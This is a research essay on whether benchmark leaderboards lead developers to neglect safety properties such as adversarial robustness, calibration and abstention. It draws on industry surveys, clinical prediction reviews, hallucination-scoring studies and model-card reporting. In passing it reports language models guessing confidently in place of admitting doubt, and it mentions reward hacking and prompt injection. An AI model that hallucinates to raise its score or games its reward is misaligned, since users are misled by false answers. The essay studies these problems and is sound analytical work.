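For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each, they spoke to the developer who led model building and the person responsible for security. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their models. (Elsewhere the paper gives this figure as 25 of 28.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations named poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and only two named adversarial examples.

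Mink and colleagues found much the same three years later. They recruited people through the freelancing site Upwork and didn't mention security in the advertisement, which made the sample less likely to include only people who cared about it. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on machine learning models, and only one had ever put a defence in place. None knew of any ready-made defence. Several said they would look for one in the libraries and cloud platforms they already used.

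Some tools did exist. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention three packages for testing models against attacks, and RobustBench has offered robust models for download since 2020. But practitioners had not come across them where they normally looked.

Missing tools are therefore partly connected to leaderboards, because developers decide what goes into a standard library. Many of the security analysts whom Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that the algorithms in PyTorch and similar libraries were already secure against manipulation. One organisation that used machine learning as a service expected the provider to supply robust models. If library developers choose training recipes for accuracy and leave safety to users, while users assume the developers have handled it, nobody addresses safety. Leaderboards could then affect products even if the people who build them have never looked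 at a leaderboard.

The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. It found that professionals with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but found no such link for a background in machine learning. It had only 12 participants, some recruited through a 2023 conference, so the answers may be older than the publication date suggests.

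### What customers ask for

In Mink and colleagues' study, the pressure practitioners felt to put accuracy first came from clients and employers. One said that a bank would not accept a loss of accuracy because it would lose money. Another thought customers would accept the loss if the threat could ruin the project. Time and staff were also short, and one participant estimated that a team with the necessary expertise could cost millions of dollars a year. That participant, a defence contractor, was the only one whose assigned work covered attacks on models, and even in defence, clients often didn't ask for protection.

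Most of these people worked on problems such as forecasting sales, estimating property values or classifying customers' images, usually with private data. Outsiders can't compete on data they don't have, so public leaderboards probably had little direct influence on this work. Yet Mink and colleagues found almost no defences among them. This counts against the hypothesis, but there is no matching sample of practitioners in fields with leaderboards, where defences could be even rarer. Rankings could also have had an indirect effect through the libraries these people used.

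There is some evidence that companies act when they see a risk. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, organisations had more protective measures if they had experienced an attack, thought one was likely, or had more experience with machine learning. An organisation's size made no significant difference. But the measures included documentation and incident response plans, so this result doesn't show that anyone trained their models differently.

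### Do rankings decide what companies deploy?

For *More than Marketing* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in research, policy or product development. All used scores to compare models. In research, a better score was often enough. One participant said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. That is too strong, since most accepted abstracts at the main machine learning conferences don't claim a record.

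People who worked on products wanted more evidence, such as trials with users or private benchmarks designed for their own task. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Nineteen interviews can't show how common this attitude is, but they suggest that rankings have more influence on research than on deployment.

Bad scores mattered more than good ones. One research engineer described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A company that abandons models when their scores drop will tend to reject adversarial training, but it has no such reason to reject temperature scaling. This can also happen without a leaderboard. Hardy and colleagues found that product teams often compare a new model with their own previous version.

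### Waiting for larger models

Some researchers expected safety problems to go away as models improved. Minderer and colleagues, for example, expected advances in accuracy to keep benefiting calibration. Anyone who believed this had a reason to work on accuracy alone.

They would have been partly right about OOD detection, because models trained on more data became much better at it. Later studies found no reliable link between calibration and accuracy. Adversarial robustness looks even less likely to come from scale alone, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take an impractical amount of computing power.

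But there is little evidence that this belief affected adoption. It isn't among the barriers that Mink and colleagues identified, and nobody appears to have asked the developers of widely used models about it.

### Medicine and weather forecasting

Clinical prediction is a useful comparison because it has few leaderboards. Researchers in this field build models that estimate a patient's risk of a disease or other outcome. Doctors may use these estimates to choose treatments, so calibration matters a great deal. The TRIPOD guidelines for papers on such models, first published in 2015, recommend reporting calibration.

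More often, researchers report discrimination, which is how well a model assigns higher risks to patients who develop the condition than to those who don't. The usual measure is AUROC, which OOD researchers also use. It depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a well-calibrated model doubled all its estimates, so that 5% became 10% and 20% became 40%, its AUROC would not change, but every estimate would be twice as high as it should be.

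*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) shows how this could harm patients. It describes a test of two models that predict cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, on two million people in the United Kingdom. NICE Framingham had the higher AUROC (0.776 versus 0.771), so it would have ranked first, but it overestimated risk. If doctors treated men whose predicted ten-year risk was at least 20%, they would treat 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 using QRISK2 and 206 using NICE Framingham.

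According to Van Calster and colleagues, systematic reviews have found that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. Four reviews give an idea of how often researchers report calibration: *Before Sepsis Strikes*, *Prediction Models for Osteoporotic Fractures Risk*, *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes* (on psychiatric patients), and *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*.

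| What the models predict | Number reviewed | Number that reported calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis and related complications after major abdominal surgery | 45 studies | 9 (20%) |
| Fractures from osteoporosis | 70 models | 25 (36%) |
| Outcomes of psychiatric treatment | 28 studies | 11 (39%) |
| Frailty in older people with diabetes | 24 studies | 20 (83%) |

For comparison, 69 of the 70 fracture models came with a measure of discrimination. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* reviewed 91 studies and found that the most common methodological problem was not assessing calibration. Only 11 of the studies mentioned following TRIPOD, although most of the 91 were published after it.

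This neglect did not spread from machine learning. Only seven of the fracture models used machine learning, and most of the others used long-established statistical methods. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* also notes that researchers assess calibration less often than discrimination, whatever kind of model they build.

The frailty studies show that a field can do better at reporting calibration, though studies that report it don't always measure it well. Sixteen of the 20 used the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which Van Calster and colleagues advise against, partly because its result doesn't show how large the error is or whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

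These reviews weaken the hypothesis considerably. Researchers often neglect calibration in a field that has few leaderboards, clearly needs reliable probabilities, and has written guidelines that call for them. The reviews also cast doubt on the idea that need alone creates enough demand for a safety property.

The comparison would be stronger if somebody had counted how often machine learning papers report calibration. If only 5% did, for example, leaderboards might still explain part of the difference. Clinical prediction also has something close to a headline metric, AUROC, even without a public ranking. The underlying cause may therefore be the habit of judging models by one number. Leaderboards can reinforce that habit, but it can also develop without them.

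Weather forecasters usually grade probability forecasts, such as a 70% chance of rain, with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Better calibration improves this headline metric. But forecasters also soon find out whether it rained, and many people plan their day around the forecast, so the scoring rule doesn't fully explain why forecasters pay attention to calibration.

### What is left for leaderboards to explain

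The rival explanations can explain most of the neglect of adversarial training on images. The method is expensive and reduces accuracy, and the attacks it defends against appear to be rare. These reasons would put off many companies even if nobody ranked models.

Calibration in released models is harder to explain this way. For example, TorchVision's developers had everything they needed to fit a temperature. User demand is the rival explanation that fits best, because users may have asked only for accuracy.

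A change in a leaderboard's scoring rule would help separate the effect of rankings from that of users' demand. Suppose a popular ranking of image models switched from accuracy to the Brier score while users' needs stayed the same. If developers started fitting temperatures and kept them in the models they released, the ranking would be the likely cause. If they calibrated only the versions they entered in the ranking, the switch would have changed their scores but not the models users get.

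## Do language model rankings reward guessing over admitting doubt?

A chatbot that doesn't know someone's birthday can guess a date or admit that it doesn't know. Most rankings of language models give zero for both a wrong date and an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help the score. Abstention (declining to answer) is therefore a safety behaviour that can directly lower a model's headline score. Since late 2025, a few rankings have penalised wrong answers. A change much like this one could separate the effect of rankings from the effect of users' demand.

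### Why guessing pays

A language model hallucinates when it confidently states a plausible falsehood. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

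Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains when unsure. If it guesses instead, it scores 68 but gives 32 false answers, on average.

Two OpenAI models show the same effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

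| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini is wrong more than three times as often. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined to guess, not because it was less able to answer correctly. When both models were told that only right answers counted and were asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

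### Ten influential tests

To see how common this scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards: the main ranking of HELM (an evaluation project at Stanford), the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench (a programming test), and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions). Nine of the ten tests they cover mark work as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even WildBench gives minimal credit for admitting doubt. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while the grading instructions allow 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

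Ten tests is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. They acknowledge that HELM includes hundreds of other evaluations, some of which do reward admitting doubt. In one bias test, for example, two people of different religions flee a bombing, and the correct answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. But that test is not part of HELM's main ranking.

In mathematics and programming, a user may well want the model's best attempt even if it is unlikely to work, but they would also want to be warned of that. SWE-bench gives the same zero to a model that submits a faulty fix and to one that admits it found no fix.

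### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence target t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining, so it should abstain. Other targets give these expected scores:

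| Target t | Penalty | If 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and earlier versions of the American SAT had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the main benchmarks should include these penalties, because separate hallucination tests rarely make it onto leaderboards. They also propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. For example, the prompt might include the rule that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns nothing.

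Stating the penalty for wrong answers avoids an argument over how large it should be. No single penalty suits every question, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. If the penalty is hidden, cautious models do worse on lenient tests and models that guess freely do worse on strict ones. If the prompt states it, one model can do well on both by adjusting how readily it answers.

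Kalai and colleagues accept that a model could follow an open rubric's stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation, because users rarely say how serious a mistake would be. Open rubrics also don't account for hedged answers such as "I think it was 1987, but check".

### Would a penalty make a safety method worth adopting?

The *Nature* paper tests this with a simple check for hallucinations. The model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the program replaces them with "I don't know". These are the SimpleQA results without and with the check:

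| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Score when the prompt states a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy and raised the penalised score for every model, so a developer would adopt it based on the penalised score but reject it based on accuracy alone.

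The check still raised GPT-5's score, from 0.05 to 0.28, when Kalai and colleagues left the penalty out of the prompt and applied it only in scoring. They also report that the method helped under an open rubric with no penalty, but there they used a version that picks the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain shows only that a second attempt helps.

All four models were badly overconfident. Without the check, each scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

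The experiment establishes what each scoring rule would reward. Nobody retrained a model, so it can't show that developers respond to the reward.

### Does accuracy-only scoring change how developers train?

Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimise scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is plausible, but the paper gives no example of a developer who dropped a remedy for hallucinations because it lowered accuracy. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they may know of cases they can't describe. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper's first version, concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and presents scoring as one reason they persist.

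Hallucination also has an earlier cause, in pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated pre-trained model's hallucination rate on such facts will be at least about the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This happens even if the data contain no errors, and it doesn't depend on leaderboards.

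Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but it sometimes makes calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The chart doesn't show what in that stage made GPT-4's confidence less reliable.

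Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, distinguishes two ways scoring could matter. A benchmark can supply the training reward, or it can influence which finished model a company releases. Experimental evidence supports the first. Ravikumar cites Yin and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rewarded only correct answers. Afterwards the model more often tried to use software tools that were not available, even though the training had involved no tools. Ravikumar also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training for reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24%, though across only two pairs of models.

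These results indicate that the immediate cause is the training reward, which a developer can change without waiting for leaderboards to change. Several research teams already train models with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Ravikumar replies that such methods will remain isolated while rankings give abstention no credit, and calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient". The evidence that reform is not sufficient is stronger than the evidence that it is necessary.

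Developers can also use the prompt to change the incentive to guess. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth. On a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% of the questions to answering 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. In further tests, the reward for abstaining had more influence than the other parts of the prompt.

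The model still answered too often. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only when the model is more than 70% sure, so more than 70% of its answers should have been right, but only 64.5% were. Simply permitting "I don't know" had a less predictable effect, and made a small Llama model decline 99.8% of the questions.

OpenAI's releases count against a strong version of the hypothesis. GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini because it declined to answer far more often. OpenAI evidently accepted the lower accuracy, perhaps because GPT-5-mini did better elsewhere or because customers complained about false answers.

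Developers could also have reasons unrelated to rankings for not reducing hallucinations. They might reject the two-answer check because it needs three calls to the model for each question instead of one, or because it withholds some right answers, which many users would dislike. Interviews with the people who choose which models to release would be better evidence than another benchmark, but there don't appear to be any on this question.

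### AA-Omniscience

In November 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a ranking that deducts points for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The score is

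Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above 50%. The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5, on its high setting, tied for the best accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it got about 49% of all questions wrong and scored roughly −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got only 16% right but scored higher, at roughly −6, because its hallucination rate was 26%. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with 36% accuracy.

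A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues point out this flaw but say it matters little in practice because every model attempted at least 42% of the questions. Ranking by hallucination rate alone would be riskier. In one 2026 version of the table, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. A model can get a rate that low by declining almost every question, just as a classifier can get a near-perfect calibration error by stating the same confidence every time.

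The main score has the opposite problem. A model that knows a lot can rank high despite frequent guessing, because each wrong answer loses it only one point. VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro once led with a score of 13 despite a hallucination rate of 88%. It got 54% of the questions right, which more than made up for guessing at nearly all the rest.

### How much abstention counts in the overall index

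More people probably look at Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, than at any one of its parts. AA-Omniscience feeds into it as two separate numbers, accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate). Their weights have changed:

| Version of the index | Accuracy | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | 8% | 4% |
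| 5.0.1 (late 2026) | 10% | 5% |

The June weights come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the latest weights come from its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy now counts twice as much as avoiding hallucinations, but wild guessing still lowers a model's index score.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its accuracy and non-hallucination rate are both 50%, so it earns 5 of 10 points for accuracy and 2.5 of 5 for avoiding hallucinations, or 7.5 in total. If it instead guesses on the 25 questions it declined and gets five right, its total falls to 5.5. It gains half a point for accuracy but loses all 2.5 points for avoiding hallucinations, because it no longer declines any questions. If all 15 points depended on accuracy, the same guesses would have raised its total from 7.5 to 8.25.

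Other parts of the index give little or no credit for admitting doubt. On HLE-Diamond, a newer version of Humanity's Last Exam that makes up 10% of the index, Artificial Analysis asks the model how confident it is but counts only whether the answer is right. The company is stricter in a legal test outside the index, giving no credit to work that contains any material hallucination.

Penalised scoring has gained some recognition elsewhere. Stanford HAI's AI Index reported in 2025 that hallucination benchmarks had seen limited adoption, but the *AI Index Report 2026* included AA-Omniscience among its tests of factuality.

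### Humanity's Last Exam and stated confidence

Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, doesn't penalise errors, but models must give a confidence level with every answer. Scale's leaderboard shows the resulting calibration error beside the accuracy. The measure resembles the expected calibration error used for image classifiers, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

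Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes calibration error as an important metric but ranks models by accuracy. In late 2026, the models in second and third place had accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44%, too close for the leaderboard to separate. Their calibration errors were 20% and 51%. The confidence of the third-placed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, therefore matched its accuracy much less closely, but this did not affect its rank.

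Kalai and colleagues object that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that always gave false answers and stated 0% confidence in them would have a calibration error of zero. Its answers would still be false, and some users ignore warnings of low confidence.

### Are newer models more willing to admit doubt?

Models' calibration on Humanity's Last Exam has improved a lot. When the test came out, models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. By late 2026, the three most accurate models had calibration errors of 39%, 20% and 51%.

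Some of this improvement can come from higher accuracy alone, without the models getting better at judging how likely they are to be right. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer has a calibration error of 82% if it gets 8% right, but only 35% if it gets 55% right. The leader, with 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%, does no better than that. The second-placed model does show better judgement, because a calibration error of 20% means that its average confidence can't have been above about 67%. Scale doesn't list a calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new model in fourth place.

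On AA-Omniscience, the best score rose from 4.8 at launch to 54 in late 2026. The company behind the test replaced it in October with a 3,000-question version that omits questions most models had mastered, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new version, which makes the rise more impressive.

Part of the rise comes from knowing more. The highest accuracy went from 39% to 68%. Abstention varies much more between models, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Two of the leading models got there in very different ways (some of these figures are worked out from the published scores and rounded):

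| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Official score | Score if errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest official score, so which of them ranks first depends on the scoring rule. A stricter penalty for wrong answers would make the gap between them much wider.

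Google's models have changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon, from the same new series, has 4%, the lowest on the current table. The new questions may account for some of the drop, but hardly all of it. Anthropic's models show no such improvement. Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old version.

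Google's change came after the Intelligence Index began to count hallucinations, as the hypothesis predicts. But Anthropic was ranked on the same index and did not make a similar change, and Google may have been responding to customers who wanted fewer false answers. One ranking and two companies are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart.

The improvement may also be smaller in ordinary use, because AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain if they are unsure and most users don't. Instructions can change behaviour a lot. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't say how to handle uncertainty, but only 1.5% when it asked for a best guess. Researchers could test Gemini 4 Carbon on the AA-Omniscience questions without the instruction. If it still declined most of the questions it can't answer, the caution that earned it first place would also be present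 in ordinary use.

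## Which safety results do developers publish with their models?

Companies usually describe a new language model in two places. The launch announcement, a blog post or press release, highlights a few benchmark scores for customers and journalists. The model card or system card is a more technical document about how the model behaves and how the company tested it. In 2025 the leading developers' announcements highlighted no benchmarks for bias, harm or security. Some of their system cards report extensive safety testing, but readers can rarely compare results between companies.

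### From conference papers to company announcements

Reviewers can ask for a missing comparison when researchers publish a score in a conference paper, but nobody reviews a company's blog post this way. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that company announcements now largely define the state of the art, for researchers as well as the public. Their data cover a single year, so they can't show how quickly this change happened.

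A company announcing a model chooses its own tests, so it can leave out a safety result that would put customers off, or a good one that it thinks they won't care about. Teams on the GLUE leaderboard couldn't leave out a bad result, because the organisers chose the nine tasks and every team had to count all of them.

### What the 2025 announcements highlighted

Baack and colleagues read the announcements for 139 model releases by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The developers highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the releases and named 231 different benchmarks in all. The team classified each benchmark by what its creators claim it measures.

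None of the 231 addressed bias, potential harms or security. For example, no announcement highlighted a benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads.

The figure of zero depends on what counts as safety. Baack and colleagues put 11 benchmarks in a factuality category that includes avoiding hallucinations, and two in a health advice category that includes safety. Counting all of these as safety benchmarks would raise the share to about 6%. One of them, SimpleQA, was the eighth most popular benchmark in the study, though models can raise their accuracy score on it by guessing.

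Mathematics was much more prominent. Ten of the 15 most popular benchmarks include it, and the most popular, the American school mathematics contest AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

Even capability scores were hard to compare, because developers often chose different tests:

| Developers that highlighted the benchmark | Share of the 231 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| One | 63.2% |
| Two | 13.0% |
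| Three | 10.0% |
| Four or five | 6.5% |
| Six or more | 7.3% |

This variety counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, that developers neglect safety because one dominant ranking leaves it out. These companies left out safety benchmarks even though they could have highlighted any benchmark or written their own. Of the 231 benchmarks, 36 came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to promote its own model.

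A better explanation may be that companies expect that capability will sell models, which fits Baack and colleagues' view that highlighted benchmarks are marketing. Leaderboards could have helped create that expectation, but a study of announcements can't show whether they did.

### Capability and responsible AI benchmarks, model by model

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records which benchmark results developers reported for seven leading models. It covers nine well-known capability benchmarks and nine for "responsible AI", a broad term that includes safety, fairness and privacy. The second group includes BBQ, which tests for social bias; StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests; and WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons.

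| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results (57%) and 5 of 63 possible responsible AI results (8%). The two previous editions of the AI Index described a similar gap.

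The table measures how far developers agree on shared tests, not how much testing each one did, because it leaves out newer or private tests for the same risks. One of its nine benchmarks, MakeMePay, comes from OpenAI's own collection of tests, so it is not surprising that rivals didn't report it. Stanford HAI says the companies test for safety internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

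### What system cards add

System cards include much of the safety testing that is missing elsewhere. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed documents from five developers and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, covering biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail about the behaviour of the whole system, including reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Google's document for Gemini 3 also included safety evaluations.

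This counts against a strong form of the hypothesis, because these companies put considerable effort into work that doesn't raise their rank. But running a test doesn't mean a company has adopted a safety method. A system card can report that a model is badly overconfident even if the company has done nothing about it.

Detailed documents are also not typical of the field. Across 100 model cards, technical categories of information appeared more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical categories often appeared less than half the time.

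Safety results from different system cards are hard to compare because small differences in procedure can change them a lot. Suppose two companies each report how often their model resists harmful requests. One tests each request once, and its model resists 98% of them. The other lets the attacker try each request ten times. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an equally safe model will resist only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of the requests. A reader who saw only the two percentages would think the second model was much less safe. The grading method also matters. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and found that the grading method caused more variation in scores than the choice of prompts did.

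*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) shows how hard it is to put the published results on one scale. It combines public evidence on ten models into seven indicators, including resistance to attacks, privacy and flattery of users. Of the 70 values, 13 were estimates. Converting the rest to a common scale did not make the underlying tests equivalent, so the paper does not emphasise a ranking.

Capability scores in system cards can have the same problem. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a score on the ECI, a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic calculated this score from a different selection of benchmarks and warned that its scores were "not directly comparable to public ECI scores".

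### Did reporting improve in 2026?

Nobody appears to have repeated the AI Index count for models released in late 2026, so it is unclear whether developers now report more safety benchmarks in common. The most recent large survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), gathered 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, either the developer or an outsider.

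The developer was the only source for 15.1% of the pairings on benchmarks for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), but for just 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. The other safety results had a source besides the developer, such as Artificial Analysis, which runs AA-Omniscience itself. However, the collection draws heavily on leaderboards and standard testing software, so it may miss safety results that appear only in the text of a system card.

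Developers still need to report their results better, even when outsiders test their models too. The survey could compare scores from different organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold. These differences are hard to explain without details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. For 180 pairings that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders supplied about 17% of them.

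### Why developers leave results out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It graded how fully each source covered seven topics, including bias, hateful or violent content, privacy and environmental costs, on a scale from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the result). It did not cover tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Developers have given some of their reasons for what they publish in interviews.

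Developers scored 0.77 on average and outsiders scored 2.64. The comparison favours outsiders because the team found their work by searching for evaluations of these topics, while developers could score 0 on any topic they left out. The more useful finding is that some developers now report less than they used to. Meta published substantial bias evaluations with its first two Llama models but only vague remarks about bias with the latest release in the study. The decline across the field was uneven, and the average bias score was higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in any other quarter since early 2023.

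Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a company, said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. A third said businesses focus on toxic content because it could damage their reputation, while bias seems less of a threat. Several said some of these topics lack good tests.

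These reasons concern sales, law, reputation and the difficulty of measurement rather than rank. They fit the demand explanation better than the leaderboard explanation, although a high rank can help sell a model. Ten interviews are too few to show which reason matters most.

### Accuracy and risk documentation on Hugging Face

The most direct statistical evidence about leaderboards comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), examined 456,545 projects that were ready to use in June 2024. Software checked whether developers had filled in the relevant sections of the model card, ignoring placeholder text. It found an evaluation in 15.9% of the projects and a description of risks, biases or limitations in 2.2%. Individuals, rather than organisations, contributed about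 88% of the projects, so these figures are weak evidence about large companies.

Chakraborti and colleagues then looked for a link between accuracy and risk documentation among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which was Hugging Face's largest competitive ranking. The leaderboard's first edition, which ran from May 2023 to June 2024, ranked language models by their average score on six tests, mostly of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. One of the six, TruthfulQA, measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so the average did not measure capability alone.

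They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic of a model is related to the odds that its card documents risks:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + terms for the other characteristics

Here p is the probability that the card documents risks. Accuracy is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely the models' scores are spread. The estimate for b₁ was −0.763. Since e^−0.763 is about 0.466, each additional standard deviation of accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds that the card documented risks.

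In this sample, 8.7% of the models documented risks, which gives odds of 0.087 / 0.913, or 0.095. Multiplying these odds by 0.466 reduces them to 0.044, which is a probability of 4.3%. So for a model with an average chance of documenting risks, one standard deviation more accuracy would roughly halve that chance.

The other characteristics are controls, which help to rule out some alternative explanations. If large teams built less accurate models and also wrote better documentation, for instance, accuracy would appear to matter even if it didn't. The controls included:

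- the size of the model, the amount of training data and the field it was for, such as medicine
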